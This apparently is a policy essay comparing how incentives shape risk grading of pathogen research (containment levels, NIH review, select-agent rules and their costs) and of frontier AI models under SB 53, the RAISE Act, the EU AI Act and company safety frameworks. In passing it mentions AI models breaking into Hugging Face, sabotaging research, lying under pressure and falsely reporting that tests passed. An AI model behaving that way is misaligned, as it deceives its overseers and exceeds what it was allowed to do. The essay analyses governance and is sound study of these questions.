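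Fear of the Act may matter more than the likely outcome of a case. Federal agencies have put similar clauses into grants to police diversity programmes, and lawyers at Bass, Berry & Sims warned that the mere possibility of liability could discourage lawful programmes. A university lawyer who has just cancelled a lawful diversity programme will probably also be cautious about a borderline virus, although the warning was not about pathogens.

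Courts may still weaken these clauses. In September 2025, a federal district court temporarily blocked some of the diversity conditions because grant recipients could not tell what the conditions prohibited, and a researcher could make the same complaint about "non-trivial likelihood". But an appeals court has since rejected a broad challenge to the diversity certification, and Ropes & Gray (2026) expects such certifications to remain in grants for the foreseeable future.

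### The cost of flagging a project

An investigator who flags a project as potentially dangerous takes on a lot of work. She and a review panel at her institution must write an initial analysis of risks and benefits before she applies. If the agency is interested, they must write a full assessment and a plan to change the experiments so that no dangerous research takes place. The independent body then has a target of 90 days to make its recommendation.

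That body was due by 18 October 2026, but it does not appear to exist yet. Guidance from the funding agencies was due by 17 November, although another passage of the policy gives them until 16 January. Harvard Medical School's list, which includes changes up to 16 November, still had the policy under future developments and showed no agency guidance. Jones Day's (2026) summary of the policy, published on 17 November, mentions neither the guidance nor a working review body.

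The delay changes the investigator's incentives. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) announced in July that work already identified as potentially dangerous would stay paused until the agency had set its own requirements. Someone who flags a project now therefore adds it to the paused work before any of that work has been allowed to resume.

A laboratory might receive $500,000 a year in federal funds, including $100,000 from one doubtful five-year project. A five-year ban would cost it $2.5 million. If the review body audits a quarter of negative attestations and spots half of the wrong ones it audits, a wrong attestation has a 12.5 per cent chance of being discovered, and the expected loss is $312,500.

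With a working review body, flagging the project might delay it by 90 days and cost about $25,000. The investigator should then flag it if she thinks the chance that it qualifies is above 8 per cent ($25,000 ÷ $312,500), which would send a lot of harmless work to reviewers. But if flagging meant losing the project, it would cost $500,000, and she would keep quiet even if she were sure it qualified. These figures leave out the False Claims Act and the influence of her conscience. They also assume that audits happen, which is impossible until there is a body to conduct them.

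So the same five-year ban could produce too much flagging or too little, depending on how well the review works. The government could miss fewer projects by making review quick, but it would then receive more unnecessary referrals, which would slow review down.

The policy may also push both harmless and dangerous projects into the middle category, "potential". A cautious investigator moves a harmless project up, while an investigator with a dangerous project has a strong reason to move it down, where it can still get funding. Baer calls the distinction critical and says that how agencies will draw it is an open question. An investigator can flag a project as potentially dangerous without changing its biosafety level, so the July policy's effect on gain-of-function labels is only indirect evidence for the claim that containment levels are too high.

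### Fines for AI developers

AI developers face a different kind of liability. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and New York's RAISE Act imposes the same requirement from 1 January 2027. The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on the makers of general-purpose models and allows much larger fines than either state law.

The table applies the decision rule to each maximum fine, using the earlier invented figures: a 40 per cent chance that the model belongs at the higher level, a 10 per cent chance of discovery and a $1 million expected share of any harm. The European figure assumes annual turnover of $20 billion, close to the revenue rate that Gallagher cited for Anthropic in spring 2026.

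| Law | Maximum fine | Expected loss from choosing the lower level |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $0.44 million |
| RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $0.44 million, then $0.52 million |
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $24.4 million |

The higher level costs $40 million in the example, so none of these fines is large enough to change the developer's choice, and the American ones are far too small. Gallagher makes the same point by comparing the $1 million fine in SB 53 with OpenAI's $730 billion valuation.

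The European fine matters more because it grows with the company's turnover. In the example, a fine of about $990 million would reverse the choice, and the maximum fine of 3 per cent of turnover exceeds that amount once turnover passes $33 billion. Anthropic's revenue has risen well above the spring rate, so its turnover may already be that high. Doubling the chance of discovery to 20 per cent would also reverse the choice, even at a turnover of $20 billion. However, these calculations assume that the regulator imposes the maximum fine, and a higher level may cost a real developer far more than $40 million. If it cost $400 million, the fine would have to be almost $10 billion.

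The American laws punish a developer for breaking its own framework, but the developer decides what the framework promises, and bigger fines would not fix that. According to Gallagher, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before SB 53 took effect. It defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them, while the more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy remained voluntary.

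SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. This exception sensibly protects honest mistakes, but it also lets a developer with ambiguous test results report a low grade without much legal risk.

A high grade may even increase a developer's legal risk, because it triggers promises that the developer can then break. When OpenAI graded its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex High for cybersecurity in February 2026, critics argued that its framework required safeguards against misalignment that the company had not fully shown to be in place. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that those safeguards were meant only for models that could also act on their own over long periods. A grade below High would have avoided this dispute. A developer worried only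 about SB 53 may be safest promising little and assigning low grades.

European law leaves less room for under-classification. The AI Act requires the makers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, regardless of what they commit to in their own frameworks. A carelessly low grade could therefore break the law directly, and in that respect the European regime is closer to the American rules for pathogen research.

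### Danger as advertising

The decision rule also contains B, the benefit of being seen to adopt a higher level, which the earlier example set at zero. Zero is probably about right for a laboratory, since few people choose a university for how carefully it handles viruses. But for an AI developer, a high level can suggest that the company is responsible and that its model is unusually powerful, and customers and investors may pay for either.

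Critics suspected AI developers of exaggerating their models' dangers before the developers had safety frameworks. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a piece of text, and withheld the full version because of concerns about malicious use. Anima Anandkumar, then director of machine-learning research at Nvidia, accused the company of hyping the model, spreading fear and obstructing other scientists who wanted to reproduce the work. OpenAI called its decision an experiment and said it was not sure it was right. The company released the model in stages. Two graduate students released a copy similar in size to the full version in August, and OpenAI published the full version in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

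OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 should be judged by what a careful assessor could have known in February 2019, when nobody had much experience with models of this kind. The fact that GPT-2 now looks harmless does not prove that the company was too cautious. The staged release is some evidence that OpenAI was sincere, because it gathered information and then changed its mind, though it may also have enjoyed the attention.

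In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, more broadly accused Anthropic of using fear-mongering to obtain regulation that would suit it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that start-ups were among the company's most important customers and that SB 53, which Anthropic had supported, exempted companies with revenue below $500 million. His reply answers the charge that Anthropic wanted to crush small rivals but doesn't address whether frightening claims help to sell Claude.

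The same suspicion applies to the restricted models of 2026. Anthropic sells Fable 5.1 to the general public and holds back Mythos 5.1, so a customer may assume that Fable must be impressive if a related model is too dangerous to release. Anthropic and OpenAI both insisted in their November replies to Axios that they give something up by being cautious, but they were answering employees who thought them too reckless, which is roughly the opposite of the charge that they overstate danger as marketing.

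In the invented example, the higher level costs $40 million and the developer expects to lose $440,000 by choosing the lower one, so it will switch to the higher level once the value of the publicity, B, exceeds $39.56 million. That is about 0.005 per cent of the $730 billion valuation Gallagher cites, so the switch would cover its cost if investors valued the company even slightly more because its model is supposedly dangerous.

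At that point outsiders can learn very little from the grade. A developer that saw only a 1 per cent chance that its model belonged at the higher level would need publicity worth about $39.99 million to choose it. One that saw a 40 per cent chance would need $39.56 million, only about $430,000 less. The grade therefore depends almost entirely on the value of the publicity. If that value is more than $40 million, the developer will choose the higher level even for a model it knows to be harmless.

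Outsiders could test whether a model is as dangerous as its developer claims, but a developer that restricts a model also restricts who can test it. Anandkumar's complaint about reproducibility is stronger for a model that costs far more to replicate than GPT-2 did. Independent evaluators with proper access are the obvious remedy, provided they can publish a finding that the model is less dangerous than its developer claims.

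A company's motives are hard to infer even when it states its findings precisely. Anthropic's amended prospectus said the company had met its threshold for automated AI research. An investor might read that as a boast, but a cautious lawyer would also have wanted it included, because American securities law makes companies liable for omitting material facts from a prospectus.

Marketing is also a weak explanation for a high grade, because a company that wants to look powerful can instead publish a high benchmark score, which requires no extra security and delays nothing. A higher grade makes sense as marketing mainly when the developer can get the label without accepting all the security requirements and delays that come with it, for instance by reading its own framework narrowly, as critics accused OpenAI of doing with GPT-5.3-Codex. A grade that leads a company to pause its own work, as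 OpenAI did with Astra, is much harder to explain as publicity.

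## The case that pressure changes the rules more than the level

An AI developer can grade its model honestly and still reduce the cost of the grade, because it writes its own safety framework. The decision rule compares C, the cost of the higher level, with what the classifier expects to lose by choosing the lower one. The examples so far have treated C as fixed, but an AI developer controls much of it. The developer can assign the right level and then drop a requirement, decide that the requirement does not cover the model in question, or change the threshold.

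In the invented example, the higher level cost $40 million, and the classifier expected to lose $440,000 by assigning the lower one. If the classifier could reinterpret the rules until the higher level cost only $400,000, it would willingly assign that level, and the level would be correct. An auditor who checked only the level would find nothing wrong, even though the developer would be spending a hundredth of the original amount on safeguards.

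Companies also revise rules because the old ones were bad, and the first AI safety framework dates only from 2023. A change is more suspicious if it comes just before the rule would have burdened the company, and if the company could have given the same reasons when it wrote the rule.

### What OpenAI's High grade required

OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex High for cybersecurity as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model belonged there. A model is High if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the model was the first to pass OpenAI's thresholds on all three of its cyber tests, which cover professional hacking puzzles, flaws in web applications and multi-step attacks on a simulated network. OpenAI regards passing all three as necessary for a High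 rating but not sufficient.

The dispute was about what the grade required. A table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists each threshold, its associated risk and the safeguards OpenAI must then have. For High cybersecurity, the safeguards column unconditionally requires protection against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment. The risk column, however, includes a condition, describing a model that could get past OpenAI's technical controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without a person directing it.

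OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had meant this condition to apply to the safeguards too, and it saw no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had the autonomy. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies' commitments, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by not following its own framework. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and found no ambiguity. California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

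OpenAI's reading is possible. It explains why the risk column mentions autonomy, and another table in the framework lists a report on misalignment safeguards as a response to long-range autonomy in any model graded High. But staff would look in the safeguards column to see what they had to do, and the condition is missing there. In April 2025, long before the dispute, the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* described cybersecurity as the only category that triggers these safeguards. That was a passing remark, and its author may not have considered whether autonomy was also necessary.

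A lack of autonomy would have helped OpenAI under either reading, because the framework allows a developer to argue that a model is safe from misalignment by showing that it cannot act autonomously. The readings differ on the burden of proof. The critics' reading required OpenAI to demonstrate the lack of autonomy in a formal report, while OpenAI's own reading required such a report only if it found autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust test for autonomy and relied on proxies. The Midas Project pointed out that the company's previous, weaker model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

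OpenAI did monitor internal use of the model, but its system reviewed activity only afterwards. The company conceded that this would not be adequate for a formal report on the risks of internal deployment.

OpenAI gave the model a High grade because it could not rule out dangerous cyber ability, but it left out the disputed safeguard because it had not found dangerous autonomy. It applied a more cautious standard to the label than to one of the label's burdensome consequences. This is good evidence for the third view, even if OpenAI is right about what it originally meant.

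In July, after OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, Fortune (2026) reported that experts doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented the same safeguard. By November, OpenAI was monitoring every internal deployment in which a model uses tools.

An accident can also lead a company to tighten its rules. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave the Hugging Face incident and early evidence about Astra as reasons for stronger monitoring, alignment and containment throughout training. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), the company paused its largest planned reinforcement-learning run while it strengthened safeguards. The 2025 framework had required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that would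 meet a Critical standard, but OpenAI had not yet written that standard. The burden of a Critical grade therefore depended on how demanding a standard the company chose to write, possibly with such a model already in training.

### Deciding that a rule does not apply

xAI, which makes the Grok models, kept its threshold but limited the models it covered. Gallagher, whose article draws on the Midas Project's records, reports that xAI's framework of August 2025 barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure. One week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9 per cent. The company explained that it had designed the model for coding, so the threshold did not apply.

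This defence has some merit, because programmers seldom ask a coding tool the kind of question that MASK contains, and a high score may be weak evidence of how the tool behaves in normal use. But a coding model also reports on its own work, and a false claim that a program passed its tests could do real damage. Gallagher argues that the risk of losing control is, if anything, greater for models that act on a user's behalf. The timing is also hard to excuse, since xAI presumably knew when it published the framework that it was about to release a coding model, and it could have written in an exemption.

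xAI's next disputed result was for Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49 per cent, just under the limit. The company may have made the model more honest to satisfy its rule, which is what a threshold is for, or it may have improved the score on this benchmark without much effect elsewhere. One number can't distinguish the two.

A similar question of coverage arises under Google's framework, which commits the company to new evaluations when an update materially improves performance. In February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model, and the new version scored 84.6 per cent on the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-2, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked for new risk evaluations, Google replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. It later added that further tests had confirmed the update was safe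 to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had already been running on the new model. If she is right, users had access to a frontier model for a week when Google had published evaluations only for its predecessor.

### Anthropic's security standard in May 2025

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the range of people its ASL-3 security standard had to protect its models against. The standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable people inside the company who are working for a government. According to the policy's changelog, Anthropic now excluded both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders, so the standard no longer covered a skilled employee who decided to steal a model without a government's help. The company activated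 its ASL-3 safeguards later that month.

Anthropic bases its defence on how it expects harm to happen. At the weapons threshold that leads to ASL-3, the danger comes from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. Anthropic thinks this is more likely to result from a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably gets round a model's filters, than from theft. Few employees could steal a model, so the company judged that they added little to the risk. At the threshold for automating entry-level research, the main worry was that the AI system would sabotage the company's work, which stronger protection against thieves would not prevent.

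The argument is reasonable, but a single employee who stole the model could publish it, giving large numbers of people access without safeguards. The small number of potential thieves makes this less likely but no less harmful. Anthropic also cited no new finding in its published explanation, so it could apparently have made the same argument when it wrote the standard. Perhaps nobody examined the list closely until staff had to meet it. People often discover that a rule is badly designed when they have to meet it, but that is also when they most want to reach that conclusion.

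Anthropic's October 2024 revision loosened some rules and tightened others. Anthropic stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and adapt as an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards, having decided that the abilities it first had in mind did not warrant ASL-3. It also allowed six months of improvements to accumulate between full evaluations instead of three, because frequent testing had left staff too little time to improve the tests. It also added a threshold for AI research and required a positive argument that each model was far enough from danger. Anyone counting revisions as evidence of pressure would need to count the stricter rules too.

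### Competitor clauses

OpenAI's framework allows the company to reduce its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must also judge that the reduction does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and remain more protective than the other developer.

The reasoning is that strong safeguards achieve little when an attacker can get the same help elsewhere. Suppose an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of getting past a rival's safeguards and a 1 per cent chance of getting past OpenAI's. If the attempts are independent, someone who tries both has a 90.1 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.1 × 0.99). If OpenAI loosened its safeguards until half of all attempts on its model succeeded, those attempts would succeed fifty times as often, but the attacker's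 overall chance would rise only to 95 per cent.

A third developer could then reason in the same way. If it also went from 1 to 50 per cent, it would add only about 2.5 points to a risk that was already high, so each company's step looks smaller than the one before. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival limits how far safeguards fall, since OpenAI would have to restore its own if the rival did. The promise to announce any change also helps, but competition could influence OpenAI's decisions without OpenAI ever invoking the clause, because the framework also lists the risk from rivals' models among the evidence for ordinary decisions about whether safeguards are sufficient.

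The exception in Anthropic's policy has grown broader. Williams and Freund trace it to a narrow provision in the 2023 policy for an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to make a serious case to the US government for regulation.

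The February 2026 policy reversed this arrangement. Anthropic now starts from a lower level of protection and promises to delay development for stronger safeguards if it has a clear lead in highly capable models, or strong evidence that all its competitors at that level have contained the risk. It acknowledges that it will often lack the information to know whether either condition is met. Uncertainty about competitors now leaves the weaker safeguards in place, when previously it would have kept the stronger ones. However, if Anthropic relies heavily on comparisons with competitors to justify going ahead, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report.

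### Candour in exchange for constraint

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, deliberately loosened the link between crossing a threshold and having to stop. The company kept its ASL-3 protections but moved stronger measures, including security against state-backed thieves, into a list of recommendations for the whole industry, saying it could not promise to follow them on its own. Karnofsky's account of the old policy suggests that one aim of the change was to reduce the downside of reporting a dangerous capability.

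The other reason was competition. Gallagher reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told *TIME* the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

In its explanation of the new version, Anthropic described a "zone of ambiguity" around its thresholds. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it could not show from these tests that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because stronger models come out before such trials finish. The company applied the safeguards despite the uncertainty, which was feasible at ASL-3 but might be impossible at higher levels. RAND, a research institute, describes security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not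 possible".

Anthropic considered defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, which is almost exactly the manoeuvre the third view predicts. The company rejected the idea because it would undermine the spirit of the policy, and openly weakened its commitment instead. Outsiders can criticise an abandoned promise more easily than one that has been quietly weakened.

Anthropic explained some changes to the thresholds less fully. The old policy had an earlier threshold for AI research, which a model would cross if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Anthropic would then have had to explain how it had reduced the resulting risks to an acceptable level. Version 3.0 dropped that threshold and kept a later one, a doubling in the pace of AI progress. According to Williams and Freund, it also removed radiological and nuclear risks without giving a reason. They suggest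 that the company may have come to think these risks were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The new version did add a category for sabotage by AI systems.

Williams and Freund defend the main change by comparing it with the alternatives. If Anthropic had kept its promise and paused, it would have fallen behind. If it had kept the promise but used the competitor clause to avoid pausing, it would have had a reason to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. They prefer a company that admits what it will not do. But they acknowledge that a pause would have been a credible warning that might have moved governments to act. They doubt that a report in which the company calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies releasing the model would have the same effect.

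A developer's honesty about danger protects people only if somebody acts on it. Let r be the chance that a developer bound by the old rule would admit to crossing a threshold and then pause. Let p be the chance that an honest report from an unbound developer would lead governments to impose equally good protection. If that protection covered only the one developer, the new policy would be better when p is greater than r. With five developers that each pose the same risk, a rule for the whole industry would do five times as much good as one company's pause, so p would only need to exceed a fifth of r.

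Both r and p look small. Williams and Freund already thought Anthropic was unlikely to really pause, which implies a small r. Anthropic, in its own explanation, complained of slow government action and a political climate opposed to regulation, which implies a small p. In November 2026, the company disclosed that it had met its threshold for automated research. One would expect this if reporting had become less burdensome, although securities law gave the company a separate reason to disclose.

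### Separate documents for the law

A developer can also choose which document the law will enforce. For SB 53, Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework that commits it to less than its Responsible Scaling Policy does. Anthropic says it has two documents because it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, for dangers such as threats to human existence, while laws define the term with specific thresholds, and because it did not want to expand the Responsible Scaling Policy to cover every legal duty. This explains why the documents are separate, but not why the enforceable one should commit Anthropic to less.

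Within two months, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. Because the two documents were separate, it only had to rewrite a voluntary policy and could leave its compliance document unchanged. Gallagher expects that an auditor would find Anthropic in compliance with that document, because the company designed it to be easy to satisfy.

OpenAI made a similar division on 28 May 2026, less than four months after the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* is now its official framework under the California law. OpenAI (2026) explained in its announcement that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and includes practices that go beyond legal requirements.

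The legal document is broader than the Preparedness Framework in some ways, but its safeguards are vaguer. It covers harmful manipulation, whereas OpenAI had removed persuasion from the older framework in 2025. It also counts an incident as severe if it causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while the older framework set the threshold at thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The middle cyber tier uses nearly the same words as the old definition of High, but the mitigations section provides for measures suited to the model and its deployment "as appropriate". Neither the tier nor that section contains the requirement for misalignment safeguards that critics had accused OpenAI of breaking.

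### Flexible rules in the laboratory

Biosafety has also moved towards flexible rules, and the scientific case for this change is strong. The fourth edition of the World Health Organization's *Laboratory Biosafety Manual* (2020) warned that the older system had led people to assume that a microbe's risk group directly determined the biosafety level. The manual sets core requirements for all laboratories and adds heightened control measures where a risk assessment, which also considers the staff's competence, shows they are needed. It reserves maximum containment for the most dangerous work.

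A rule that set the level from the microbe alone would over-classify much hospital work, such as testing blood for HIV. In a country with one high-containment laboratory, that could leave most patients without a test. A flexible rule can also raise the level, for example when researchers plan to aerosolize a microbe that is usually handled safely on a bench.

But a flexible rule is harder for outsiders to check. Under an automatic rule, anyone who knew the microbe could look up the level and see that a laboratory had chosen a lower one. Under a risk-based rule, they would also need to know the procedures, volumes and staff training, and then repeat the assessment. In the earlier example, when the chance of discovery was 10 per cent, a fine had to reach about $990 million to change the classifier's choice. If flexible rules cut that chance to 1 per cent, the fine would have to reach about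 $9.9 billion.

The informal tier BSL-2+ usually means a BSL-2 room in which staff follow some BSL-3 practices, such as wearing extra protective equipment. This flexibility can be sensible when the added danger comes from one or two steps, and American guidance has long recommended BSL-3 practices in a BSL-2 room for growing modest amounts of HIV. But the practices work only if people follow them every time, while the inward airflow of a BSL-3 room protects the corridor even when someone is careless. Institutions also differ on what the "plus" includes, so a reader who sees BSL-2+ in a paper can't be sure which precautions the researchers took.

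Whether BSL-2+ makes work safer depends on the level the committee would otherwise have chosen. The extra practices reduce risk if the committee would have approved BSL-2, but if it would have required BSL-3, the intermediate tier saves the institution the cost of a new room and leaves staff with less protection. The label is the same in both cases, though the committee minutes that NIH now expects institutions to post might show which level the members discussed first.

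## What a higher containment level costs a laboratory

Moving a two-year project from BSL-2 to BSL-3 might cost a university about $25,000 if it already has a suitable laboratory, and several million dollars if it has to build one. Both figures are well below the $40 million in the invented example. Few projects are candidates for BSL-4, so the choice is usually between BSL-2 and BSL-3.

### Building and running the rooms

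Most of the extra expense comes from controlling the air. A BSL-2 laboratory can be one large open room shared by several projects. *BSL conversions*, an article by the architects Flad in Building Design+Construction, says a BSL-3 laboratory must keep its air flowing inward and almost always needs fine filters on the exhaust. The machinery takes up a lot of space. Sandia National Laboratories' *BSL3 Issues for Consideration Prior to Building a New Laboratory* (2008) advises planners to allow about 3.8 square feet of building for each square foot of usable laboratory.

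In October 2018, Michigan State University estimated that a BSL-3 laboratory for newly hired scientists would cost $1.5 million to $2.5 million. Six months later, Bollman (2019) told the trustees in *Project Approval* that the budget was $3.5 million. The money would pay to convert part of an existing building for up to five faculty members. The plans included animal rooms and showers for work with specially regulated pathogens, so a laboratory without them might have cost less.

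The University of Kentucky's *Upgrade/Renovate/Expand Research Labs Capital Project* (2022) describes a similar overrun, from $2.5 million to $4 million, after designers found that a biosafety laboratory needed its own rooftop air unit and a stronger roof. The document doesn't state the laboratory's biosafety level, but air handling is the kind of expense that BSL-3 adds. When an investigator proposes BSL-3 work at a university without BSL-3 rooms, nobody yet knows how much the rooms will cost.

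Costs vary widely between countries and types of laboratory. A tuberculosis laboratory in Uganda cost about $130,000 to build in 2009 and another $242,324 to equip, according to *Feasibility of establishing a biosafety level 3 tuberculosis culture laboratory*. Kazakhstan's national reference laboratory, which opened in 2017, cost $102 million. *Significance of High-Containment Biological Laboratories Performing Work During the COVID-19 Pandemic* puts the Kazakh laboratory's maintenance at $10 million to $15 million a year and cites an industry estimate that yearly maintenance costs 10 to 15 per cent of the construction cost. By that estimate, Michigan State would spend $350,000 to $525,000 a year.

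Several sources allow a direct comparison of running costs. Tradeline's *Benchmarking Operational Costs at Containment Facilities* (2012) reports on a survey that the Pirbright site carried out with an engineering firm while planning an upgrade. The survey compared eight sites in six countries, including Pirbright, and adjusted the costs to British conditions. Sandia offers a rule of thumb. VIMS, a marine science institute in Virginia, lists its charges for space in *Rental Rates*, and Kansas State University lists its own in *Schedule of Charges*.

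| Source | BSL-2 | BSL-3 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tradeline (2012) | $29 per square foot a year | About $90 | 3.1 |
| Sandia (2008) | Not given | Not given | 3 |
| VIMS (undated) | $1.22 per square foot a month | $4.36 | 3.6 |
| Kansas State (2023 prices) | $154 a day for 190 square feet | $162 a day for 200 square feet | 1.0 per square foot |

Kansas State's other BSL-2 rooms are somewhat cheaper, but the gap with BSL-3 is still small. This may be because its BSL-2 rooms, which support a high-containment institute, share that building's expenses, or because the university charges its own scientists less than the full cost of BSL-3. In either case, an investigator choosing between those rooms pays almost none of the threefold difference in running costs.

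A BSL-3 laboratory must also be tested regularly to show that it still works. *Biosafety and Biosecurity in European Containment Level 3 Laboratories* (Pastorino, de Lamballerie and Charrel, 2017) lists the minimum regular checks, which include air pressure, airflow, filters, door interlocks, backup power and autoclaves (steam sterilisers). Replacing a fan or duct may require retesting. According to *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories*, certifiers also commonly assess emergency plans, staff training and maintenance records. Sandia counts yearly certification as an operating expense, so its threefold figure already includes certification.

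Training fees are small by comparison. The University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Pricing*, an undated list of charges for a shared BSL-3 laboratory, gives a $1,050 project fee that includes training for the principal investigator and two staff, plus $105 for each additional person. Housing animals costs much more. Kansas State charges its own scientists $405 a day for a BSL-3 room with ventilated cages, plus $5,684 to set it up and clean it afterwards. A 90-day study would cost about $42,000 before feed and veterinary staff.

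### Time lost before and during the experiments

Michigan State expected its laboratory to take about 17 months from permission to plan to the end of construction. An institution that already has BSL-3 space may still face such a wait. The university was already using two BSL-3 trailers, and both were full.

Review is also slower for more hazardous work. ABSA International (2026), the professional association for biosafety staff, recommended in March that NIH allow expedited review of familiar risk group 2 work while keeping full committee review for groups 3 and 4. After review, staff need training and, for some pathogens, a course of vaccination. Once the experiments begin, they have to put on protective equipment for every visit and work in rooms that hold few people. Instruments in the main laboratory are of little use for live samples that cannot leave the containment suite, so the investigator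 may have to buy duplicates or do without.

These delays matter most to people early in their careers. A junior professor usually has four to eight years to earn a permanent post, largely on publications and grants, and universities seldom extend the deadline when a containment room is finished late. Meanwhile, a competitor who already has access to a BSL-3 laboratory may publish first.

### The 2018 case studies

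The fullest account of how American pathogen rules burden researchers comes from a 2018 project by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, the National Defense University and the engineering company Parsons. *Historical Case Studies for the Opportunity Cost Analysis*, by Berger, DiEuliis and colleagues, examined two sets of federal rules. The select agent regulations control listed pathogens and toxins, with extra security for the most dangerous, called Tier 1. The dual-use research policy then in force required special review of seven types of experiment with 15 listed agents.

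The team interviewed researchers, safety staff, public health and veterinary laboratories, and companies. It separated the direct demands they described, such as money and time, from the losses that followed, such as abandoned projects and departing staff, and considered how those losses might weaken national biodefence. The case studies show how these problems arise, but the team did not estimate the total loss across the country and interviewed too few people to establish how common each problem was.

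Background checks caused much of the delay. A check took one to a few months for an American citizen and often much longer for a foreigner. People still waiting needed a colleague to escort them and could contribute little to the work. Some laboratories stopped hiring foreigners for these projects, and several institutions cut back or ended visits by outside scientists. For Tier 1 agents, checks and suitability assessments could cost over $2,000 a person. In France, laboratories that handle the country's listed pathogens are restricted zones. Pastorino and colleagues report that laboratory directors there must vet everyone who wants to join and can face criminal penalties for breaking the rules.

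Paperwork slowed the people who had clearance. One researcher estimated that he spent 20 to 25 per cent of his time on administration, and graduate degrees involving select agents took one to two years longer than average.

A 2017 rule on killed samples required laboratories to show, with their own data, that their methods for inactivating a pathogen worked, but its text did not spell out the costs. Validating the methods cost from about $100,000 for two BSL-2 agents to several million dollars for larger collections. Samples had to stay in the BSL-3 suite until a biosafety committee approved the method, and almost a year later several virus laboratories were still waiting. Some committees had applied extremely strict standards because they did not want their institution to appear careless. This is direct evidence of the defensive caution that is said to make committees set biosafety levels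 too high, although here they were judging a laboratory method.

Some scientists responded by changing what they studied. Many ended their research on the original SARS virus after it joined the select agent list in 2012. Some biologists use small amounts of botulinum toxin as a research tool. Those amounts were exempt from the select agent regulations but came under the dual-use policy. At one university, five of the ten investigators in the programme for exempt amounts withdrew because of the policy, and at another, nine of ten did. They switched to other reagents or altered their research. How much science was lost depends on how good the substitutes were, which Berger and colleagues did not measure.

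Institutions also gave up their select agent registration, 27 in 2015 and 16 in 2016, when roughly 280 remained registered. Some had changed their research focus or moved the work elsewhere, so the regulations do not explain every departure.

These findings are weaker evidence about biosafety levels than they first appear. The institutions that had stopped hiring select agent researchers kept hiring people to study other BSL-3 organisms, such as the tuberculosis bacterium, which suggests that the vetting and penalties attached to listed agents deterred them more than the BSL-3 rooms did. The vetting and penalties apply to listed agents at any biosafety level, so writing BSL-2 on a form doesn't avoid them. A scientist can avoid them by choosing a different organism or a weakened strain, and if that really is less dangerous, the lower level is correct.

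Adding a pathogen to the list can also threaten research that is already under way. The National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009) warned that long-standing programmes would be at risk if an institution could not find secure rooms or if a researcher failed the background check. That year GAO, the US Congress's audit office, noted that nobody had evaluated the cost or effectiveness of programmes for vetting staff. The 2018 case studies give no total, which suggests that little had changed.

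### Reputation and local opposition

A high-containment laboratory can attract opposition before it opens. *How to fix biosecurity?* (Katsnelson, 2008) reported that Boston University had promised psychological tests, iris scans and video surveillance to calm fears about its BSL-4 laboratory. Gigi Kwik Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist, warned that heavy surveillance would make it harder to recruit the best scientists. A BSL-3 conversion inside an existing building may attract less notice. At Michigan State, people on campus could comment during planning, and Bollman reported that the design addressed their concerns.

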